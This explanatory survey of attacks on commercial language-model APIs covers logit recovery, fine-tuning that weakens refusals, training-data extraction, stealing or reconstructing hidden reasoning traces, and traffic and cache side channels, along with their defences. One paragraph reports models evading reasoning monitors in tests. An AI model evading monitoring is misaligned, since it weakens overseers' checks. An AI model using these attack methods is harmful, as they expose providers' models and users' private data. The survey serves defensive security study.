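Tighter limits on the returned log-probabilities and on logit changes may not stop the attack. In one variant, the interface returns only the top token's log-probability, and the customer can only lower a token's logit by 1. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.6 and a hidden token has 0.1. Lowering the hidden token's logit by 1 cuts its 0.1 to about 0.037 before rescaling. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then raises the top token's probability to about 0.640. The attacker can calculate the hidden token's original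 probability from that rise, although small errors make this method less precise.

If an interface lets users set a token's bias, an attacker can recover logits even when the interface returns no log-probabilities. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the top-five method.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The team suggested refusing requests that use both settings, or replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. They also proposed adding small random components to the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is. In their demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

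### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They studied a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and estimated that such an attack would cost under $1,000.

OpenAI's API returned slightly different probabilities when the team repeated a query, which complicated the measurements. The team suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They told the copies apart by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which they left unbiased.

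From nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities, Finlayson and colleagues found a drop in the singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. They nevertheless estimated the model's width as 4,096, reasoning that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty responses could only make the model look wider. Their explanation for the high measurement is plausible but still a guess, whereas OpenAI checked the numbers that Carlini's team obtained. Finlayson and colleagues then inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models of that width are about that size. That figure depends on the width estimate and on OpenAI having followed common design practice.

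The same work showed that an attacker has to make the largest batch of API calls only once. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, recovering one full set of probabilities takes about 20,000 calls under ideal conditions. Once an attacker has about 4,096 full sets, each new one takes only about 800 calls, because it is a combination of those already collected. Anyone with the collection could publish it. A provider that restricts its interface after such a leak therefore remains more exposed than one that restricted it from the start, at least until it changes the output layer.

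Finlayson and colleagues concluded that removing logit bias would be effective, since they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Carlini and colleagues were less confident. They warned that logits might also leak over many queries if users had unrestricted control over temperature, which sets how random the output is, and over the number of candidate tokens the model samples from.

### Fine-tuning interfaces

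A provider that removes scores from its ordinary API may still return some through its fine-tuning API. While a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the service may report the training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the answers in the customer's training examples. For language models, this is usually the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens. A loss of 0.22 on a one-token answer means the model gave that token a probability of about 0.80.

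The training loss is a coarser signal than a list of log-probabilities because the service may average it over many tokens and examples, and each reading requires a training job. But it covers text that the customer chose, including answers that the model would almost never produce and that a top-20 list would omit. By comparing losses, an attacker can learn which wording brings the model closer to a desired answer, the information a score-based evasion attack requires. A buyer who asks only whether the ordinary API returns log-probabilities would miss this source of information.

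Fine-tuning also lets customers change how the model behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. The model learns to refuse during its original training, which sets the same parameters that a customer's examples adjust. A customer could deliberately train the model to comply, or could accidentally weaken its refusals with harmless examples in which the model always does as asked. Fine-tuning does not affect separate filters that check inputs and outputs, so a fine-tuned service depends on them more. The provider's safety tests on the original model are also weak evidence that the customer's version is safe.

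The customer's own data is also at risk if outsiders can query the model fine-tuned on it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on emails from the energy company Enron and compared the training emails with others held out at random. Passages from the training emails were easier to extract, and the gap grew with passage length, though it was generally small. The most exposed texts included form emails, standard notices and passages with very unusual wording. A company that trains a support assistant on past correspondence could have both standard and unusual texts in its files.

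### What current interfaces return

The 2026 list of interfaces by Liu and colleagues also records whether customers have "decoding control", meaning they can adjust how the model chooses tokens, for instance by setting the temperature or the number of candidates.

| API | Token probabilities returned | Decoding control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Yes |
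| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Up to 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Up to 20 | Yes |
| Google Gemini | Up to 20 | Yes |

*What do your logits know?* likewise reports that Gemini and several OpenAI models return 20 scores. The table covers model families, but a provider can set a different limit for a particular version or withdraw the feature, so a buyer needs to check the documentation for the exact model.

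Returning only the top 20 scores reduces what an adversary can learn about a private input, but doesn't eliminate it. In one experiment in *What do your logits know?*, three open models that accept images answered yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contained some object. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to determine from the models' scores (logits) whether the photograph also contained a person, which the question had not mentioned. With several hundred logits, the classifiers were right 90 to 92 percent of the time. When the researchers simulated an API that returned only the top 20, accuracy fell to between 58 and 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

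The signal is weak for any one photograph. But in tests on computer-generated scenes, classifiers using the top 20 scores beat chance after as few as 100 training queries. Someone who sees the scores from thousands of private images could therefore learn something about the collection as a whole.

### How output settings affect the extraction of training text

Decoding controls can make it easier to get a model to repeat its training data. To measure this, Liu and colleagues proposed a security level b, at which even the best attacker needs an expected 2^b queries to obtain any protected passage of a given length. This is one query at b = 0 and about 1,000 at b = 10.

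Suppose a protected passage continues with three tokens that the model ranks first, second and fourth at their positions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02. With ordinary sampling, the chance of producing all three is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0009, so an attacker would need about 1,100 tries. An attacker who controls decoding can limit the model to two candidates for the second token and raise the temperature until both are almost equally likely, which increases the chance of the right token from 0.05 to nearly one half. Doing the same with four candidates for the third token increases its chance from 0.02 to nearly one quarter. The chance for the whole passage is then almost 1/8, so b is about 3.

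If the correct token at position t has rank r_t, the attacker's chance is at most the product of 1/r_t over all positions. This is deliberately a worst-case measure, which assumes that the attacker has the protected text in advance and uses the best setting for every token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker wouldn't know the ranks.

The experiments tested the method on open models with different simulated interfaces, so the results are not measurements of commercial APIs. The tests on Llama-3.1-8B used 10-token passages from a public collection of web text. Many of these passages would take an estimated 1,000 tries to guess from the preceding words with another language model, but only about one with access to Llama. Some passages from outside the training data were also easy to obtain, so a verbatim match doesn't prove that the model trained on that document.

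Fixed decoding settings can limit extraction. When the model could choose only from the 40 most likely tokens, standard sampling extracted about 1.5 percent of 50-token passages, even with 100,000 tries per passage. The model could not produce any passage containing a token ranked below 40. A provider that fixes this limit makes the model's writing somewhat less varied, but also caps the share of passages that an adversary can extract with any number of queries.

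Liu and colleagues also recommend returning fewer token probabilities. The evidence for this is weaker, because part of the benefit comes from how they calculate the risk. They use 1/r_t for tokens in the returned list and the model's ordinary probability for the rest, so a shorter list automatically lowers the estimate. An attacker who controls the number of candidates might still make a hidden token more likely without seeing its score.

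Training may matter more than either setting. Within about 4.3 billion expected queries, an attacker could extract 20 percent of the tested book passages from the original Llama model, but only 0.4 percent from a version with instruction training and further training against verbatim repetition. Most attackers could not make nearly that many queries, but the comparison suggests that two models behind identical interfaces can carry very different risks.

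### Legitimate uses of scores

Scores are also useful to honest customers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time. A company can check this on its own cases and then send low-confidence answers to a person. Without scores, the company has to estimate confidence another way, such as by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers.

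Evaluators also need scores. The extraction measure above requires the rank of every token in a protected text, and outsiders cannot get those ranks from an API that returns only text. Hiding scores can therefore prevent customers and regulators from measuring the risk that the provider says it is reducing.

Finlayson and colleagues make the strongest case for auditing. A model's full outputs carry a signature of its output layer, which the team used to tell one training checkpoint of a small open model from those just before and after it. If the outputs change but the signature stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changes completely, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. A customer could also detect a vendor selling someone else's open-weight model as its own, although the vendor could prevent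 this by fine-tuning the model slightly.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits of returning scores outweigh the harm, since knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor copy it. That is reasonable for width, but scores also help adversaries with evasion and membership inference and can reveal private inputs.

These uses don't all require the same access, though. Calibration uses log-probabilities and banning a word uses logit bias, but neither needs both, so a provider can refuse requests that combine them without affecting either use. Signature audits need full outputs, which a provider could offer to approved auditors under a query limit.

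A buyer can make the same distinction within its own systems by keeping scores in internal logs and out of anything an outsider receives. Proofpoint told customers they could remove the score header without making the filter less effective, because the header's main purpose was to pass results to their own downstream systems.

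## Experiments on copying a model from its answers and hidden reasoning

A competitor can train a model on the text an API returns, even if the API returns no scores. In the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues, written solutions passed on more of the original model's skill than full scores did. Providers of reasoning models therefore hide part of the text too. Before answering, a reasoning model generates a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, in which it tries approaches and checks its results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return the final answer and at most a summary of the trace.

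In 2026, several research teams tested whether hiding a model's reasoning trace protects it from being copied. They found that hiding the trace makes copying take more work, but that the answer and summary often contain enough to train on. Most of their evidence comes from small models learning mathematics.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer collects questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of the teacher's reply more likely, given the question and the tokens before it. For a question x and a reply with tokens y₁ to y_n, it minimises

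−Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where p is the student's probability and the sum runs over all n tokens. After enough examples, the student answers new questions in a similar way.

Developers openly distill models all the time. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. Companies call it "adversarial distillation" when someone copies a model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that such a copy can have the original's core capabilities without its safety measures.

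A student model usually learns more from a trace than from an answer because the trace shows a method. If the question is 17 × 24, the bare answer, 408, is useful only for that question. A trace that works out 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408 shows a procedure that works for other numbers too. If the student gets each of the three steps right 90 percent of the time, it reaches the correct answer about 73 percent of the time (0.9³), even if it could almost never produce 408 directly.

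Hiding a model's reasoning trace protects less when the final answer repeats more of the method. A multiple-choice answer reveals little of the method, but a proof has to include its steps, and a program contains most of what a student model needs to learn.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without recovering its parameters. The student has its own architecture and may be a fraction of the teacher's size. Carlini and colleagues did recover parameters, but these were output layers, which can't produce answers by themselves. A distiller gets only the skills that the questions cover, often in a weaker form, while someone who steals the complete weights gets everything the model can do.

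### Encrypted traces that other models could read

A model may need its earlier reasoning later in a conversation. To avoid storing this reasoning, providers send it to the customer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. The provider's servers then decrypt the block for the model.

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted these blocks even when a customer reused one in a different session, submitted another user's block, or passed one to a different model from the same provider. The researchers inferred that each provider used a single key for all its customers.

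The researchers passed blocks of encrypted reasoning from strong models to weaker, cheaper ones, which had less training against revealing hidden reasoning, and got them to write out the contents. This did not require breaking the encryption or persuading the strong model to reveal anything. Every Gemini model tested could read the traces of every other. The same was true of the Claude models, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's traces. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read traces from all the earlier GPT models in the test.

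The team had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so it compared the text's length with the number of hidden reasoning tokens that providers report and charge for. On 120 competitive programming problems, the two were usually close. A weaker model making up the reasoning would be unlikely to get the length right so consistently, although matching lengths don't prove that the words match. The recovered traces also contained details that the official summaries left out.

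The flaw exposed customers as well as providers. Developers often publish logs of their work with AI coding tools, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information. Genuine user sessions alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Some users had removed sensitive details from the readable part of a log but could not see that the encrypted part also contained them. In other cases the model had added the information from its memory of earlier sessions, and it had never been in the user's input.

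Providers can fix this by restricting where a block works. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026) reports that the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks after the providers acknowledged their findings. This restriction does not stop someone from reconstructing the reasoning from what the API is meant to return.

### Reconstructing a trace from the answer

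In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used public traces from an open model to train a second model to reconstruct a detailed reasoning trace from a question and its answer, with or without a summary. They then applied it to answers from a different model and trained a student on the results. The reconstructed trace has to reach the same answer by sensible steps, but it doesn't have to match the hidden trace.

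The team first targeted DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that shows its reasoning, so that they could compare the reconstructed traces with the real ones. They trained the reconstructing model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on 10,000 examples from a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. The overlap score below measures how many tokens the reconstructed and real traces share, with 100 meaning complete overlap.

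| How the trace was obtained | Average length in tokens | Overlap with the real trace |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen, with answer and summary | 979 | 35 |
| Trained Qwen, with answer only | 5,434 | 49 |
| Trained Qwen, with answer and summary | 4,972 | 53 |
| Real DeepSeek-R1 trace | 6,131 | 100 |

The summary added only four points to the overlap. Zhang and colleagues think this understates the summary's value, because it also helps the reconstruction get individual steps right. But the small difference suggests a provider can't solve the problem just by removing summaries.

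The team then targeted GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that hides its reasoning traces. Its summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and were typically about a quarter the length of the reasoning. A Qwen student with 7 billion parameters trained on the reconstructed traces scored 31.6 percent on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. The same student scored 19.7 percent when trained on the weak open model's own traces. Since the weak model also supplied the examples for the reconstruction, much of the difference probably came from GPT-5.4 mini.

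A second result looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4 percent on the MATH500 mathematics test after training on reconstructed traces, and 16.4 percent after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. But training on short answers can damage a model that already reasons well. In the same paper, Qwen's score on this test fell from 71.2 to 61.0 percent after training on answers alone. Part of Llama's 36-point gap may therefore come from damage caused by training on the summaries and answers. The reconstructing model in this case had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger source than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so some of Llama's skill may have come from DeepSeek-R1.

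### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Zhang and colleagues stopped after distillation, but a company building a competitive model would probably continue with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model tries each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests of defences gave misleading results because they left this stage out.

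Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to start from. If a student has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving a problem, it will almost certainly fail all of 100 attempts and have no success to learn from. If distillation raises that chance to 1 in 50, the student has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and further training can make success routine. Poor traces may therefore produce enough correct attempts for reinforcement learning, even if the student is still wrong 98 percent of the time after distillation.

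The team's measurements fit this explanation. Distillation increased the number of problems that students could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning improved their accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did. Combining the two gave the best accuracy.

To test summaries as a defence, the researchers used an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that they could compare real and reconstructed traces. A small model summarised the teacher's reasoning, leaving out full derivations. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with no special training for the task, then expanded the summaries and answers into new traces. The student was another Llama model of the same size. Immediately after distillation, the student trained on reconstructed traces was less accurate than one trained on the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two students were essentially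 equally accurate on two difficult mathematics tests, and both did better than one that had reinforcement learning without distillation.

The team then used reasoning summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, it also recovered the full reasoning traces with a variant of the method by Panfilov and colleagues. Students trained on the summaries again performed similarly to those trained on the full traces after reinforcement learning. The team could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already blocked the recovery method.

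All the students that went through both stages had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and all the problems were mathematical. The details missing from a summary might matter more with a larger student or a long programming task. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that this is untested, but argue that serious attackers would use reinforcement learning at any scale. They did not optimise their method, so an attacker might get better results.

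### Traces altered to spoil distillation

Providers could also return a trace that a person can follow but that makes poor training data. *Protecting the Trace* (2026) says such "antidistillation" methods aim to hinder the student while keeping the teacher's performance. It reports that existing methods often need heavy additional training or a stand-in for the student, which is a problem because the provider doesn't know what model the attacker will train.

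Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a well-known method that changes which tokens the teacher chooses so that the text harms a student trained on it. They applied it at three strengths to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student.

| Strength | Loss in the teacher's own performance | Effect on the student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
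| Low | 10% | Almost none |
| Mild | 30% | Almost none |
| High | 86% | Lasting damage |

The altered traces made the students worse immediately after distillation, so the defence appeared to work at first. Reinforcement learning then removed this disadvantage at the two lower strengths. These students also outperformed one trained only with reinforcement learning, so the altered traces still helped the attacker. At the highest strength, the damage lasted mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Even the lowest strength would be hard to justify commercially, since paying customers would lose a tenth of the model's performance.

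This method was tested only on very small models, and newer methods may do better. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) design alterations with detectability in mind. Detectability matters because an attacker who can recognise altered traces can discard them. Rewording is also a problem for any defence that depends on subtle patterns in the text. In the attack by Javaheri and colleagues, a separate model expands the summaries before the student sees them, so everything is already reworded.

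Refusing to answer is more reliable, because a student can't learn from an answer the teacher never gives. Javaheri and colleagues consider this sensible for narrow, dangerous subjects and cite Anthropic's decision to block cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5. Refusing questions about mathematics or ordinary programming would make the product useless.

### OpenAI's internal tests

In November 2026, OpenAI reported large improvements in its protection of hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal evaluation in which automated attackers, adapting their approach, tried to make a model reveal the protected reasoning it had generated while answering an earlier prompt. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, adds that the results combined six attacker models with black-box access. It also gives figures for a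 second test, in which the attackers sought the reasoning behind the current request.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to recover | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 to refuse extraction attempts and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs. It also restricted the reuse of encrypted reasoning between sessions, models and organisations. Each block of encrypted reasoning is now tied to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read blocks from GPT-6.2. These restrictions address the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues found. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) adds that classifiers also scan the instructions that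 the model sends to outside tools, because hidden reasoning could leak through them.

Small flaws in the test are unlikely to explain a fall from 54.0 to 0.2 percent. But OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and chose the attackers. It also changed the model and the safeguards at the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one measure. Even at the lower rate, 100,000 attempts would recover about 200 traces, compared with 54,000 at the higher rate, if the rates applied to every attempt and OpenAI didn't block the attacker first.

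The test also measured only how often attacks recovered hidden reasoning. The attacks by Zhang's and Javaheri's teams start from answers and summaries that the API returns to every customer, so its 0.2 percent success rate is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra resists them.

OpenAI also used coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks to measure how much more cyber capability a student model acquires when it trains on the teacher's hidden reasoning. Each training run started from the same pretrained student. The baseline student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. The comparison student also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

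After the first stage of training, in which the student imitates the teacher's text, exact traces usually gave better results. Accounts differ on the results after reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* (2026) says the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, when the student could use more computing to answer. O'Shei reports an advantage after both stages and mentions no such condition.

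The first two accounts are compatible, and they fit the findings of Javaheri and colleagues reasonably well. Reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of exact traces, though in OpenAI's study some of that advantage remained when the student had a lot of compute. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. But both students had learned from the teacher, so the comparison measures how much the exact traces add to the visible material, not how much a competitor can learn from the visible material alone.

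### Detecting a copying campaign

If providers can't remove the useful information from each answer, they can try to identify customers who are collecting answers in bulk. A single request rarely reveals this because, as Javaheri and colleagues point out, a mathematician and a competitor may both ask for the same proof. A long series of difficult questions that systematically covers a subject is more suspicious, especially if the customer asks no follow-up questions.

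Honest customers can produce the same pattern. A company comparing vendors may send thousands of test questions, and a developer with permission to distil a model will look the same as one without it. Since copiers are rare, even an accurate detector would flag many honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

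IT之家 reports that OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026. This number measures effort more than accuracy, because it doesn't distinguish copiers from customers the company flagged by mistake.

Spreading requests over many accounts makes detection harder. Zhang and colleagues needed answers to only 10,000 questions for their experiments. An adversary with 1,000 accounts could ask ten questions from each, fewer than many ordinary users ask in a day. In one campaign that OpenAI reported, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests, or about four each. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to link the accounts through shared wording, timing, payment details or network addresses. Strict linking rules can also group honest customers who use the same reseller or software. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from public reports that providers have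 mostly detected such groups in hindsight, and they regard real-time detection as an important unsolved problem.

A provider can also look for evidence of copying in a suspect model. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrite reasoning traces to make them less useful for training and to plant a mark that the provider can verify later. The mark might be an unusual association between two things, which a model trained on the traces would learn along with the useful material. The provider can then check for the mark by asking the suspect model about that association.

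The strength of this evidence depends on how often an unrelated model would give the planted response. With 20 planted associations and a 5 percent chance of matching each one by accident, an unrelated model would match one on average, and five or more only about once in 400 tests. This assumes the matches are independent, which they may not be. Customers also publish model outputs on the web, so a developer who never used the API could unknowingly train on marked text. The test could also miss a real copy if rewording or further training erased the mark. A correct match comes too late to stop the copying, though it might support a legal claim.

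### What customers lose

Hidden reasoning is also evidence of how a system reached its answer. O'Shei argues that customers pay for these tokens and need them to supervise agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. He says the reasoning is not always reliable but is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who could read it might stop an agent before it deleted the wrong files, while someone with only a log of its actions would find out afterwards. A summary is less useful if it omits the sentence that would have alerted the reader.

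OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning for this purpose, so it evidently considers the traces informative, but they don't prove good behaviour. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model was better at evasion in some tests. A customer who sees only summaries can't run this imperfect check and has to rely on the provider's monitoring.

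Customers also can't verify their bills. They pay for each hidden token, but only the provider can count them.

The new restrictions on encrypted reasoning also have a practical drawback. Applications often shorten or edit a long conversation to save money, or switch to a cheaper model partway through. Portable blocks let the model keep its earlier reasoning through such changes. With GPT-6.2, if an application edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it.

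## Measurements of what timing and network traffic reveal

The attackers described so far could read at least part of a model's output. Someone who sees only another user's encrypted traffic can still learn something from the length and timing of messages, which encryption does not hide. A customer who shares a server with that user can also learn something from how quickly the server replies.

### Packet sizes

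Most chat services stream a model's answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message. An observer who knows that number can subtract it from a message's encrypted size to get the length of the text.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NETECHO* that each packet from DeepSeek's chatbot contained 102 bytes of fixed material, so a 107-byte packet held a five-character token and a 109-byte packet held a seven-character one. The word "severability", which DeepSeek splits into "sever" and "ability", would produce packets of those two sizes. Many other pairs of tokens have the same lengths, but far fewer long sequences of tokens both match the observed lengths and make sense.

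To observe the traffic between a user and an AI service, someone has to be on the network path between them, as a Wi-Fi operator, an internet provider or a government agency might be. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents in companies, reports that they reconstructed 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent.

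### Intervals between packets

The same observer can record when each packet arrives. Many services speed up generation by proposing several tokens at once and checking them together. When the text is predictable, the model accepts more of the proposed tokens and they arrive in a burst. The observer can count the tokens in each burst without knowing their lengths.

Zhang and Wu's team tested how much these counts reveal by asking services medical questions on ten topics, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Using only the counts, the team identified the topic in 73 percent of conversations with DeepSeek's chatbot, 78 percent with a Qwen model that the team hosted itself, and 11 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o API. How much the timing reveals therefore depends heavily on how the host generates and sends tokens.

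### Identifying one topic among many

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used both packet sizes and the intervals between packets to test 28 commercially hosted models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier on the encrypted traffic: a set of decision trees, a recurrent neural network and an adapted language model. They held back 20 of the 100 versions from training to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

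The scores below combine precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100 and guessing scores about 50. Each score comes from the best of the three classifiers.

| Model | Sizes only | Intervals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0 | 64.3 | 99.9 |
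| DeepSeek-R1, hosted by DeepSeek | 99.4 | 65.4 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.6 | 76.7 | 98.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1 | 80.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5 | 67.7 | 71.2 |

Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97. Packet sizes usually revealed more than the intervals between packets, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time. For Claude 3 Haiku, combining sizes and intervals worked much better than using either alone.

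McDonald and Bar Or collected this traffic before several providers introduced fixes, so the scores don't describe those services today. The experiment also covered only one topic. Few random Quora questions are about financial crime, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise short legal answers in general. Distinguishing money laundering from tax fraud could be harder.

### False alarms

The test data contained nearly as many questions about money laundering as unrelated ones, but in real traffic almost nobody asks about it. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer would catch a fifth of the money laundering conversations without any false alarms (100 percent precision at 20 percent recall).

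That projection depends on a small test. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100 to 10.5 percent when recall rises to 50 percent. A single false alarm among roughly 2,340 ordinary test conversations would produce exactly this drop, so "100 percent" seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in that test. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 2,340 ordinary conversations would have a 37 percent chance of passing such a test.

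Suppose an observer uses that classifier on a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering. At 20 percent recall, it flags 20 of the 100 and about 427 of the ordinary ones, so more than 95 percent of the flagged conversations are false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projection conservatively.

An observer who watches the same people for months can do better, since random errors would rarely flag an innocent person several times. But the errors may not be random. A bank's compliance officer, for example, could set off the classifier every day.

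### Reconstructing whole conversations

Zhang and colleagues designed the NetEcho attack to recover both the victim's prompt and the model's response. The attacker must know which application the victim uses and have access to it. In the main experiments, the attacker first sent the application 5,000 to 10,000 medical or legal prompts and recorded the traffic each one produced.

The attack then works in stages:

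- A classifier identifies the victim's topic, and a search finds recorded conversations with similar traffic.
- A language model on the attacker's machine writes a response in the style of those examples, choosing only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
- A reasoning model guesses several prompts that could have led to this response.
- The attacker sends the guesses to the application, keeps those whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

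The table gives the share of conversations whose topic the classifier identified, out of ten topics, and how closely the reconstructed responses matched the real ones character by character. Before reconstruction, the examples from the search were already on average 32 percent similar to the real medical responses and 42 percent similar to the legal ones.

| Application | Topic identified: medical, legal | Response similarity: medical, legal |
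|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 98%, 93% | 45%, 90% |
| DeepSeek API | 94%, 89% | 38%, 71% |
| GPT-4o API | 73%, 81% | 47%, 49% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92%, 89% | 85%, 86% |
| Self-hosted Qwen chatbot | 92%, 90% | 48%, 94% |
| Self-hosted Qwen API | 87%, 86% | 33%, 72% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95 percent, but they count a reconstruction as successful if its similarity to the original, averaged over prompt and response, is at least 50 percent. This standard is lenient for their data. The medical prompts all followed one questionnaire, so the examples from the search were already 94 percent similar in meaning to the victim's prompt. With the GPT-4o API, the reconstructed legal responses were slightly less similar in meaning to the originals than the examples were. The evidence that the attack recovers the original wording is strong for some applications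 that send tokens one at a time, but weak for the GPT-4o API.

The attack is cheap, though. Recovering 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in API fees and took 150 hours of GPU time. A larger test with 100 legal topics cost $1,000 in API fees, and the classifier still identified the topic in 92 percent of conversations with the GPT-based chatbot.

### Faster replies from a shared cache

Before a model generates its first token, it computes intermediate values for every token in the prompt. Serving software often stores these in a KV (key-value) cache. When a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses the stored values and starts answering sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the difference on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using prompts that shared their first 2,119 tokens. The first token arrived after 33 milliseconds with the cache and 150 without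 it.

If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and doesn't have to see the victim's traffic.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They used one account to send prompts of 5,000 random letters and another to send prompts with the same first 95 percent, then compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts. Seven providers shared caches between customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search, not the chat models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude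 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing its cache between customers. The timing test can miss a cache, as it did with DeepSeek, which reported cache use in its API responses.

The team could not extract unknown prompts in practice. An attacker has to guess each next token correctly, and the time saved by one extra cached token was too small to detect reliably. Sending a guess also puts it in the cache, which spoils any repeat measurement.

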